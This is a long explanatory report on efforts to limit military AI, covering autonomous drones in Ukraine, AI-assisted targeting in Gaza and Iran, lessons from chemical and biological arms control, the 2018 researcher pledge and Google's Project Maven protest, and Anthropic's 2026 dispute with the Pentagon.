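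The United States wants these weapons too. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that the 2025 National Security Strategy promised American dominance in autonomous weapons. Pentagon head Pete Hegseth followed it in January 2026 with a memo on speeding up AI adoption.

Armies used gas widely in the First World War and were disappointed, whereas armies now trying AI guidance are so far ordering more of it. Scharre and Lamberth write that armies in that war had 66 million gas shells to fire, and that gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1% of the war's dead. That is more than 700 shells for each death. The ratio is crude, because gas also wounded many soldiers and forced others to fight in masks, but it helps explain why planners in the next war did not expect gas to be decisive.

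### Choosing targets in Gaza and Iran

Most military AI doesn't attack anything. Decision-support software sorts intelligence or proposes targets, and people decide whether to attack. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that an AI system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a name. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were only tools for analysts.

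On 28 February 2026, the first day of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, a Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) cites a Military Times investigation that found the likely cause was a targeting failure. The Maven Smart System, an AI platform that Palantir supplies to the Pentagon, had processed old data that still listed the site as a military compound, although the building had been a school for more than a decade.

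Wan and colleagues rely on a press investigation, so it is uncertain how much the AI contributed to the mistake. Old data can mislead people without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade partly because officials had used outdated maps. But the faster software produces targets, the less time officers have to check each one and notice, for example, that it is a school.

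These cases are better evidence of how much armed forces rely on such software than of how well it works. Its main attraction is speed, since a commander with more targets can attack more often, but a longer list helps only if the targets are real. A ban on autonomous weapons would probably not cover either system, because people approved the strikes. Unless governments also agreed on how carefully an officer must check the software's proposals, the ban would leave unregulated an important way in which AI already affects who dies in war.

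### Where would a ban draw the line?

In June 2026, Ukraine announced that an interceptor drone had shot down a Russian attack drone with 95% of the process, from launch to impact, automated. The operator needed only one click, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). If that click approves the target, the interceptor is not an autonomous weapon, but a programmer could turn the same machine into one by removing the need for the click.

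The drones in the ministry's trial raise a similar problem. They attacked while their pilots' hands were off the controls, yet the ministry says that a human still decides on every strike. Both can be true, because a drone that loses contact after its pilot has chosen a tank is much like a guided missile. If the drone finds that the tank has gone and picks another one, it is an autonomous weapon, although the two attacks look the same from the ground.

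An army can therefore add autonomy to many weapons, including drones, missiles, ships and guns. Scharre and Lamberth compare AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine. They argue that a general rule of "no AI" in war would resemble a promise in the late 19th century to fight without industrial technology. Governments did limit some products of industry, such as exploding bullets, so they might limit some uses of AI. But they would first have to say which ones, and an army might not be able to tell whether its enemy had obeyed.

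An inspector can test a sample from a shell for mustard gas. According to the CNAS study, however, a "smart" bomb may look exactly like a "dumb" one, because the difference is in the software. Inspectors would have to examine the code, and few armies would let a rival learn how their weapons recognise targets. A government could also change the code after the inspectors left. An army could restore a deleted targeting program from a copy the same day, whereas Russia would need years to replace the chemical weapons it has destroyed.

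The overlap between civilian and military technology makes the problem worse. A model that recognises vehicles in video can count cars at a junction or find tanks in a field. The same engineers can build both versions and run them on the same chips. Wan and colleagues note that an army could adapt a logistics or surveillance model to choose targets.

Chemicals have civilian uses too, so the CWC's general purpose criterion allows them for purposes the treaty does not prohibit, in quantities consistent with those purposes. A treaty could apply the test of purpose to software, but not the test of quantity, because a single copy can be duplicated onto a million drones.

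The CNAS study suggests several ways around this. Governments could limit features that outsiders can see, for example by banning all small armed drones, with or without AI. By 2026 such a ban would have meant asking Ukraine to give up the weapons behind most of its strikes, though in 2022 it looked like a sensible way to prevent swarms of drones that hunt people.

Governments could instead regulate how machines behave. Such rules might work for autonomous warships that meet at sea in peacetime, but they would be much harder to enforce in battle, where an observer can't see whether a person or a machine chose a drone's target. Governments could also restrict access to advanced chips. That might slow work on systems that need a lot of computing, but it would probably do little to stop weapons like those in Ukraine's trial, where the guidance ran on drones that needed to carry only two kilograms.

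### Four weapons compared

The number of states that have to cooperate is also growing. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones a year in 2022. By 2025, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million a year of the kind a pilot steers through a camera. Most of those drones had no autonomous guidance, but an army can add it.

The table applies Scharre and Lamberth's criteria to four weapons. The grades are rough judgements based on each weapon's history, and Scharre and Lamberth do not score the weapons this way.

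| Criterion | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horror | Very high | High | High | Disputed, because the wounds are ordinary |
| Military utility | Low in battle, some for covert killing | Low against protected troops, higher against others | Low, because armies have substitutes | High for drones that face jamming |
| States that must cooperate | Many could make them, though few have tried | Many, but two held over 90% of declared stocks | Those with advanced laser industries | Many, and the number is growing |
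| Clarity of the line | Fairly clear, except in defensive research | Clear | Clear, because it depends on the design | Poor |
| Verification | Very difficult, with no inspectors | Good for declared stocks, poor for hidden ones | No inspectors, but little reason to cheat | Very difficult |

Autonomous weapons do worse than chemical weapons on every row of the table. The row on horror is the most debatable. A soldier killed by an autonomous drone dies from the same explosive as one killed by a piloted drone. Sean Watts, a legal scholar whose work Scharre and Lamberth draw on, found that armies have resisted bans on weapons whose wounds their field hospitals already know how to treat. People who object to autonomous weapons mostly object to a machine making the choice to kill, and a photograph of the victim can't show that.

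That objection still has some force. Ukraine's ministry stressed human control in the same announcement that celebrated its autonomous drones, which suggests that it expected people to be uneasy. But Iraq also said it supported the rule against gas while breaking it, so such statements are not good evidence of restraint.

An arms control treaty can work even with poor verification. Wan and colleagues studied 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. The ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors either. Inspection matters more when a weapon is useful, because a government then has more to gain by cheating and more to fear from others who cheat. The BWC's lack of inspectors became a serious weakness once Soviet leaders came to value germ weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have that weakness from the start.

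### Could early rules still help?

In 1980, David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology. When a technology is new, people can still control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, it has become difficult to control. An article published by the ICRC (2019) applies this dilemma to autonomous weapons. Renic, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that the best opportunity to control a weapon comes between these two stages, when people expect a battle-ready version soon.

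The campaign against blinding lasers succeeded at about that point, in the year manufacturers began advertising them. For autonomous weapons, the point may have come around 2015, when the open letter's signatories expected them to be feasible "within years, not decades". It has probably passed for small drones, now that both armies in Ukraine use AI to guide them, but perhaps not for weapons that armies are still developing.

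Later negotiators can build on a rule even if it fails at first. In 1868, European governments renounced exploding bullets. When Britain developed bullets that expanded in the body, other governments appealed to the earlier ban, and they prohibited expanding bullets in 1899. The declaration against gas shells from the same year failed in 1915, but it was a forerunner of the Geneva Protocol.

Bombing from the air is a less encouraging example. AI resembles aircraft more than gas in one important way, because armies wanted more AI and more aircraft after trying them. In 1899, governments banned the dropping of explosives from balloons for five years. By 1907, aircraft looked more promising, and several great powers declined to renew the ban. Lawyers drafted detailed rules in 1923, but governments never adopted them. When war began in 1939, Britain, France and Germany accepted President Roosevelt's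 appeal not to bomb civilians, but Germany then bombed Polish cities.

Governments did not agree on detailed rules for air attacks on land targets until 1977, 78 years after the balloon ban. Bombing killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in between. The early efforts had preserved the idea that civilians deserved protection, which probably improved the later rules. Researchers who campaign for a treaty now may likewise be helping to write one that works much later. That is worthwhile, but it is not what the 2015 signatories asked for.

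### Would great powers want limits?

Great powers sometimes have selfish reasons to restrain a new weapon, as Meselson argued about cheap germ weapons. In 1907, Britain supported a longer ban on bombing from the air partly because it feared that aircraft would threaten its navy. Armed drones could pose a similar threat, since they let a country with little money destroy an enemy's expensive tanks and ships. The United States, Russia and China might come to see a limit on autonomous weapons as a way to protect their lead.

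This argument has two problems. First, when Nixon gave up germ weapons, he had nuclear weapons to use in their place, but there is no comparable substitute for a drone that can attack without a radio link. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable also resist jamming, but they can fly only as far as the cable reaches. Second, the great powers want autonomous weapons themselves, as the American strategy shows. Watts found that powerful states have often tried to restrain weapons that threatened their position but have rarely succeeded.

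They may therefore prefer to keep the weapons and limit exports, but that would be difficult too. Scharre and Lamberth report that the spread of drones has already greatly strained a 1987 agreement meant to slow the sale of missiles and unmanned aircraft. A government can refuse to sell a finished drone more easily than it can stop someone from copying software.

### Narrower rules

Governments can adopt rules narrower than a general ban. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* calls for moving beyond a "ban or bust" approach. In 2025, an international commission of experts recommended one such narrower rule, which would leave the decision to launch nuclear weapons to humans.

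This rule does much better on most of the criteria. The prospect of a computer starting a nuclear war is horrifying, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and "a human must decide" is fairly clear. Automation has some military appeal, because a government might fear that a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could respond. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for that reason, but left the final decision to people.

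The CNAS study notes that a rival probably couldn't observe how a state uses AI in nuclear command, so compliance with the rule would be hard to verify. But a government would gain little by secretly giving a computer the power to start a nuclear war, and it would bear much of the risk itself. The rule is easier to agree on largely because governments would give up so little, as with the ban on blinding lasers. It would not restrict the drones they are buying.

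A ban on autonomous attacks against people would require armies to give up more. It could still allow interceptors that shoot down other drones, and perhaps drones that attack tanks, so Ukraine could keep much of what it tested in September. It would also cover the weapons that many people find most disturbing. But vehicles have people in them, so the treaty would have to specify whether a truck full of soldiers counts as a vehicle or as people. Compliance would also be hard to check, because an army whose drones can already recognise trucks could train them to recognise soldiers.

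## What did AI researchers' pledges and protests change before 2026?

In 2018, AI researchers went from signing letters to refusing work. More than 2,000 people pledged to have no part in lethal autonomous weapons, about 50 professors boycotted a South Korean university, and thousands of Google employees demanded that the company leave a Pentagon program. The university and Google both yielded within months. By the end of 2025, however, the university had taken on more military research, Google had withdrawn its promise not to make weapons, and another company had turned the Pentagon program into a business potentially worth $1 billion or more.

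### The 2018 pledge

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, announced the institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) at an AI conference in Stockholm on 18 July 2018. Signatories promised not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, or support anyone who did. More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed by then, according to Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*. The pledge now has 5,218 signatures.

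Google DeepMind signed as an organisation. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes that DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, also signed, as did Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research.

Unlike the 2015 letter, which asked governments to act, this pledge bound the people who signed it. But most of them gave up little by signing. The pledge covered only weapons that kill without a person making the final decision, and Conn explains that it left out drones under human control and systems that only defend against other weapons. A signatory could still write software that finds targets for an officer to approve. Few signatories were likely to be offered work on a fully autonomous weapon anyway, whereas the physicists who boycotted Star Wars in the 1980s turned down grants they might well have won.

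Tegmark called the weapons "as disgusting and destabilizing as bioweapons" and wanted governments to deal with them in the same way. But the signatories wrote that autonomous weapons have "characteristics quite different from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons", because a single group could easily start an arms race that governments lack the means to control. If they were right, a pledge by most researchers would not be enough, since the few who refused to sign could start the race.

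Nobody checks whether the pledge's signatories keep their word. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers to sign, hoped it would work by shaming the weapons' developers. The pledge may have led some people to turn down jobs, but such refusals rarely leave a public record, and no government or company is known to have dropped a weapon because of it.

### The boycott of KAIST

In February 2018, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) opened a military AI centre with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. The partners said in their announcement that they were joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, asked KAIST's president to assure him that the institute would not build such weapons, and was not satisfied with the response.

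On 4 April, Walsh and more than 50 colleagues from 30 countries announced that they would not visit KAIST, host its researchers or join its projects. *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among them. The boycott would last until KAIST's president, Shin Sung-chul, promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". He did so within days, and the boycott ended on 9 April.

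KAIST gave up very little. It had already denied any intention of building autonomous weapons when Times Higher Education contacted it about the letter (*Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off*). During the boycott, it said it would continue its work with Hanwha and its defence research. Park (2018), in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'*, lists the centre's four main tasks as a command system, navigation for an unmanned submarine, pilot training and object tracking. Shin's promise did not rule out any of them. Object-tracking software can keep a camera on a vehicle, but it can also steer a drone into one, as Ukraine's tests in 2026 showed.

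KAIST's military work then expanded. In 2019 it won a seven-year project to host a defence AI centre, and in August 2020 Hanwha Systems signed a new research agreement with it. In May 2023, the South Korean army opened a research centre on the campus, the first the country's military had set up inside a civilian institution, according to KED Global's *S.Korean Army opens Future & Innovation Research Center at KAIST* (2023).

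That July, another Hanwha company opened a laboratory there for unmanned military vehicles. Its researchers were to develop ways for a vehicle to cross rough ground without prior information and find its position despite jamming, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology*.

In July 2025, KAIST and the missile maker LIG Nex1 agreed to set up a "Defense Autonomous Systems Research Center". The two were already working together on swarms of unmanned machines, including their use for surveillance and interception, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KAIST and LIG Nex1 to Collaborate*.

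KAIST may still have kept its promise, because a person could approve each attack by a swarm. But outsiders cannot check, and the promise never defined "meaningful". The boycott showed that foreign colleagues can quickly get a public statement from a university that wants their respect. It did not reduce military AI research in South Korea, or even at KAIST.

### Google leaves Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces, beginning with software that picks out objects in drone footage. Google joined that September through a contractor, so its role wasn't public until journalists revealed the deal in March 2018. Google's executives played it down as a $9 million contract, but The Intercept (2018) reported that the company expected it to bring in $250 million a year.

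Google employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that the company "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". Their reasons were partly commercial. According to the letter's text in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, they predicted that Maven would irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent. They also rejected the excuse that Microsoft and Amazon were doing similar work.

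More than 3,100 Google employees had signed the protest letter by the time The New York Times reported on it, in an article excerpted by CNAS. The number of signers later passed 4,000, and at least a dozen people resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). More than 700 academics signed a separate letter demanding that Google end its A.I. drone contract with the Pentagon.

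On 1 June, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract would lapse in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven". *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) reported that the company hoped to prevent a rebellion. This is the clearest recorded success of AI researchers' protests. Google had wanted to expand the work, but within three months of the contract becoming public, it decided not to renew it.

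A week later, Pichai published a set of principles under which Google would not build AI for weapons, or for other technology whose main purpose or use was to injure people or directly help injure them. The principles also ruled out surveillance that violated international norms. The employees had asked for more than this, and Google said it would keep working with armed forces in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training and recruitment. Greene was still pursuing a much larger Pentagon cloud contract, but Google withdrew from the bidding that October, saying the work might conflict with its principles and that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications.

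### Maven without Google

The protest did not stop the Pentagon from using Google's software. Lawfare reports that Google's algorithms supported Maven's work in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. The Maven team then kept using them, with another company maintaining them, until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped its military work. The takeover therefore interrupted the use of the algorithms more abruptly than the protest had.

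Palantir, a data company with many government customers, had begun working with the Maven team in 2018 on a platform for displaying footage and the objects detected in it. The prototype became the Maven Smart System, which later handled the outdated data on the school in Minab. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. That is more than 100 times the $9 million that Google's executives mentioned. It can't be compared directly with the $250 million a year that Google had hoped for, because a ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend, usually over several years.

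Google's departure may have slowed Maven, because the Pentagon lost a partner with some of the world's best image-recognition researchers. It is unclear how long any delay lasted. The departure also ended any influence Google's employees had over how the Pentagon used the software, and left more of the work to a company whose staff were less likely to object.

The employees might answer that they were mainly responsible for what Google did. They had written, "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties". By that standard, their protest succeeded for several years, and it failed only if its purpose was to keep AI out of American targeting.

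### OpenAI and Google change their rules

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI forbade customers to use its models for "military and warfare". The new rules it published that day omitted the phrase but still banned using its services to develop weapons or harm people. The company said it had wanted clearer rules, and that some national security work, such as a cybersecurity project with the Pentagon's research agency, fitted its mission.

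In December 2024, OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, an American arms company, on defences against drones. Some employees questioned the deal internally, but OpenAI went ahead. In June 2025, OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and Google, Anthropic and xAI won similar ones the next month.

Google removed its weapons pledge on 4 February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the new principles in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". They thought democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should cooperate on AI that "supports national security".

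Google's old principles excluded weapons as a category. Under the new ones, Google itself decides case by case whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh" its risks, and it promises to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Their post did not mention that Google had removed the pledge, as Fortune (2025) noted. Senator Markey's office published a letter that criticised Google's vague language and cited a 2021 article about the company's return to Pentagon work. In December 2022, Google became one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Competition with China may have been a sincere reason for the change, but Google had been rebuilding its military business for years and had a commercial interest in removing the restriction.

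Hassabis signed both the 2018 pledge and the 2025 post. The two do not strictly conflict, because the pledge covered only lethal autonomous weapons and the post did not announce that Google would make any. But Google's broader rule had mattered more for DeepMind's staff, because it bound their employer and also covered weapons with a human operator. After Google dropped that rule in February 2025, staff who had signed the pledge had only their personal promises.

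### Belfield's explanation

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, studied these protests in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), when the gains still looked secure. Belfield attributes the successes to a shared culture and the bargaining power of scarce talent. AI researchers went to the same few conferences, published on the same websites and felt strongly responsible for their work. Companies also struggled to replace them, and specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Belfield quotes Hassabis, who said in 2019 that the best thing researchers could do was "vote with their feet", because there were too few of them to meet demand.

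He analyses the researchers both as an epistemic community and as employees. As an epistemic community, they could influence governments through their expertise, as the experts behind the 1972 missile treaty had. As employees, they could harm a company that ignored them. Google was particularly vulnerable because it depends on the public using its products, whereas Palantir relies on a smaller number of large clients.

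Belfield was unsure how long this would last. Universities were training many more AI specialists, and newcomers might not share the older researchers' values. Companies might also move from research to routine implementation, which requires less skill. The lack of unions and widespread non-disclosure agreements already favoured employers.

AI researchers made less use of their expertise than they could have. Vignard (2018), in *Manifestos and open letters*, observed that few delegations at the UN talks on autonomous weapons included technical experts, and that few scientists attended unless invited to speak. Not all scientists thought the weapons were dangerous. Vignard warned that governments might dismiss open letters as advocacy, and wanted researchers to explain what the technology could not yet do reliably. For example, AI systems failed in unfamiliar surroundings, and an enemy could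 design inputs to fool them.

That was the kind of argument that had helped Meselson against germ weapons, and in 2018 AI researchers could still make it honestly.

The part of the theory about scarce talent failed even though researchers were still hard to replace. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered some of them pay packages worth more than $100 million, yet Google dropped its pledge. Scarcity gives employees power only if they can organise and find somewhere better to go, and both had become harder.

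In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) interviewed a former Google employee who had resigned over Maven. The former employee said the company had learned from the protest and closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Belfield had listed mailing lists and chat rooms among the tools that made organising possible. Layoffs, including 12,000 at Google in 2023, also made protest riskier for employees who were not star researchers.

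Google also became less tolerant of employee protests. In April 2024, it dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The following month, nearly 200 people at DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, according to Time, but Google kept the contracts.

A threat to leave is also less effective when competitors have the same policy. In 2018, a researcher who objected to Maven could move to another leading laboratory that did no military work. By the summer of 2025, four of the leading American AI companies had Pentagon contracts, so a researcher who quit one of them over military work had fewer places to go. Belfield's theory depends on the supply of researchers relative to demand, but it also matters whether any of the employers competing for them would refuse Pentagon work.

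Belfield also calls employees "veto players" because the government and company managers needed their agreement before leading AI firms could work widely on autonomous weapons. On Maven, Google's employees could veto Google's participation, but the Pentagon did not need their consent to hire Palantir. Employees could block a program only if they had a veto at every company able to do the work.

### What researchers told surveys

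The best survey of AI researchers' views on military work ran from 16 September to 13 October 2019. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, contacted 3,030 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 524 of them (17%) responded. Each respondent considered two of three kinds of military or intelligence work and said whether they would support or oppose researchers doing it in the country where the respondent worked or studied. The table gives average scores on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

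| Type of work | Strongly opposed | Average score | Opponents who would do nothing if their employer took it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 58% | −1.3 | Under 1% |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | 20% | −0.3 | 4% |
| Military logistics | 6% | 0.5 | 8% |

Among those who opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid such a project. 42% of the opponents (31% of all respondents) said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation decided to do this work. A quarter of all respondents said they would speak out in the media or online.

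A laboratory would be in serious trouble if 31% of its researchers left, but the share who would actually leave may be smaller. The question combined resigning with threatening to resign, which is much easier, and people may overestimate their own courage. At Google, about a dozen of more than 4,000 signatories, or roughly 0.3%, resigned over Maven. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Maven was not an autonomous weapon and the company gave way before most signatories had to decide. In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16% of those working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, which suggests that leaving is more common than the Google figure implies.

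The sample also probably underrepresents the people with the most bargaining power. Compared with non-respondents, respondents were more likely to work at universities and had fewer citations.

Even if every respondent was sincere, a government could still find staff. Judging by the figures, roughly a quarter of respondents did not oppose work on lethal autonomous weapons. If the other researchers Zhang and colleagues contacted had similar views, more than 700 people from just two conferences would not oppose such work, far more than most biological weapons programs employed.

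The survey shows a norm against one kind of weapon rather than against working for the military. Respondents slightly favoured logistics work and only mildly opposed surveillance work. Maven, which analysed surveillance footage, was closer to surveillance work, although 59% supported Google's decision to leave the project and only 9% opposed the decision.

Surveys of people in industry have found more willingness to do defence work. In a 2020 study by Aiken, Kagan and Page, most of the American AI professionals who responded were positive or neutral about working with the Pentagon, though they were warier of battlefield projects. In 2022, James Ryseff and colleagues at the RAND Corporation reported that about a third of respondents at three Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with AI uses involving lethal force, but that most respondents accepted many other military uses.

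These results may be out of date, because Zhang's respondents answered more than two years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Someone who opposed autonomous weapons in 2019 may object less to a drone defending Kyiv, or may be more worried after seeing what such drones can do.

### Defence firms and other countries

Google's employees had joined a company known for search and email, and some were shocked to find themselves working on a military program. People who join Palantir or Anduril know what to expect. A norm among researchers may therefore sort people between employers, as treaties may sort states, more than it stops military work. Researchers who object go to universities or consumer companies, leaving the firms that build the weapons with people who don't object. As this sorting becomes more complete, protest becomes less likely inside the companies where it could do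 most to stop a weapon.

Much less is known about researchers outside the United States and Europe, the regions Belfield concentrated on. The signatories of the KAIST boycott included one professor from mainland China, Zhi-Hua Zhou of Nanjing University, but nobody from Russia, Israel or South Korea. That is weak evidence of what researchers in those countries believed, because they may have faced greater risks in signing, and Walsh may have had fewer contacts there.

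Zhang and colleagues found broadly similar opposition to lethal autonomous weapons among respondents from different national backgrounds, including those who took their first degree in China. But very few respondents worked in China, and people who build careers abroad may differ from those who stay. Respondents with Chinese first degrees also trusted China's government and military significantly more than those with American first degrees did.

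There is even less evidence about researchers' views in Israel and Russia. Many Israeli engineers serve in military technology units before starting civilian careers, so they may find defence work more normal than Google's employees did. Russian researchers who object have good reason to keep quiet, since the government prosecutes people for criticising the war in Ukraine. When Google cited global competition to justify dropping its pledge, it was partly assuming that researchers in rival countries would not refuse such work. That may be true, but nobody has published a good survey of those researchers.

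## What happened in 2026 when an AI company refused the Pentagon's terms?

On 26 February 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use it for every lawful purpose. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified work. This is the most direct test so far of whether the people who build AI can restrain a state by refusing, because the Pentagon was already using Claude and wanted to use it more, and this time a company's leaders refused, not just its staff.

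### Two limits and a deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Most of the dated facts here come from the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026, Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what military users asked Claude to do, and could not enforce the limits technically.

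In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered his officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree to the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, a category Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

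Amodei refused publicly on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. He also said that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

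Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was mostly technical. He called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence, but wrote that today's AI was "simply not reliable enough" for them. He had offered to help the Pentagon make it more reliable. Like Meselson's case against germ weapons, this argument will no longer apply if the technology improves. Unlike the signatories of the 2015 letter, he did not ask for a ban.

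The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons and simply wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The only autonomous weapons he ruled out were those "that operate without human involvement", according to a fuller version of his statement in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic replied that the Pentagon's latest contract wording had made "virtually no progress" on either limit (Fortune, *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands*, 2026).

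If Parnell meant what he said, the two sides disagreed less about what the armed forces should do than about who should decide. The dispute is therefore a good test of whether a supplier can impose limits on a state, but a poor test of whether refusal can stop a weapon the state wants.

### The penalty for refusing

On the afternoon of 27 February, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told federal agencies to stop using its products, allowing the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the armed forces could do business with Anthropic, even on civilian work.

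The Pentagon did not act as if it feared sabotage. Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a memorandum on 2 March calling Anthropic "a hostile party" that might disable Claude during a war. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said "we are very close here". In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, which the company was offering for defence against cyberattacks. The National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying Mythos, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

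Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company estimated that the full penalties could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times as much. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. Anthropic had a reason to give the court a high estimate, and a court order soon limited the damage. Still, other companies could see that refusing the Pentagon might cost far more than the contract in dispute, and much more than leaving Project Maven had cost Google.

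### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its agreement within hours of the breakdown. It published extracts the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added stronger wording on surveillance on 2 March. The table compares those terms with the limits Anthropic wanted to keep.

| Subject | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | AI may not independently direct them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
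| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with data the government buys |
| Checking compliance | No view of how the Pentagon uses the model | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud, with its own filters and security-cleared staff |

The wording of OpenAI's weapons clause is weaker, because it forbids only what law or policy already forbids. It cites a Pentagon directive that, as the contract describes it, requires thorough testing of autonomous systems but does not ban them. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limit by changing its policy. It also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need to run the model on board, and the contract covers only models in the cloud.

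That is a reasonable point about drones that lose their radio link, but a model in the cloud could still propose targets for an officer to approve, as the software used in Gaza and Iran did. Anthropic's limit would not have prevented that either.

OpenAI's terms may be easier to enforce. Anthropic had to trust the Pentagon, much as the parties to the BWC have to trust one another. OpenAI says it can check for itself that the Pentagon is keeping to the limits, although no outsider has confirmed this. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, but he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract.

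Anthropic's refusal probably influenced this wording. OpenAI's announcement lists three "red lines", two of which match Anthropic's, and compares its safeguards with Anthropic's by name. The sentence OpenAI added on 2 March about bought data closed the gap Amodei had described four days before. OpenAI also said that the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use its services. It presented these changes as spelling out a commitment the Pentagon already shared. Neither side has published the negotiations. OpenAI also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and to settle the dispute with Anthropic.

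### Employees try to hold a common line

On the day Amodei published his refusal, more than 100 Google workers wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for similar limits on its Gemini models, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Alex Turner, the Google DeepMind research scientist who organised the letter, said about 250 people signed within a day or two.

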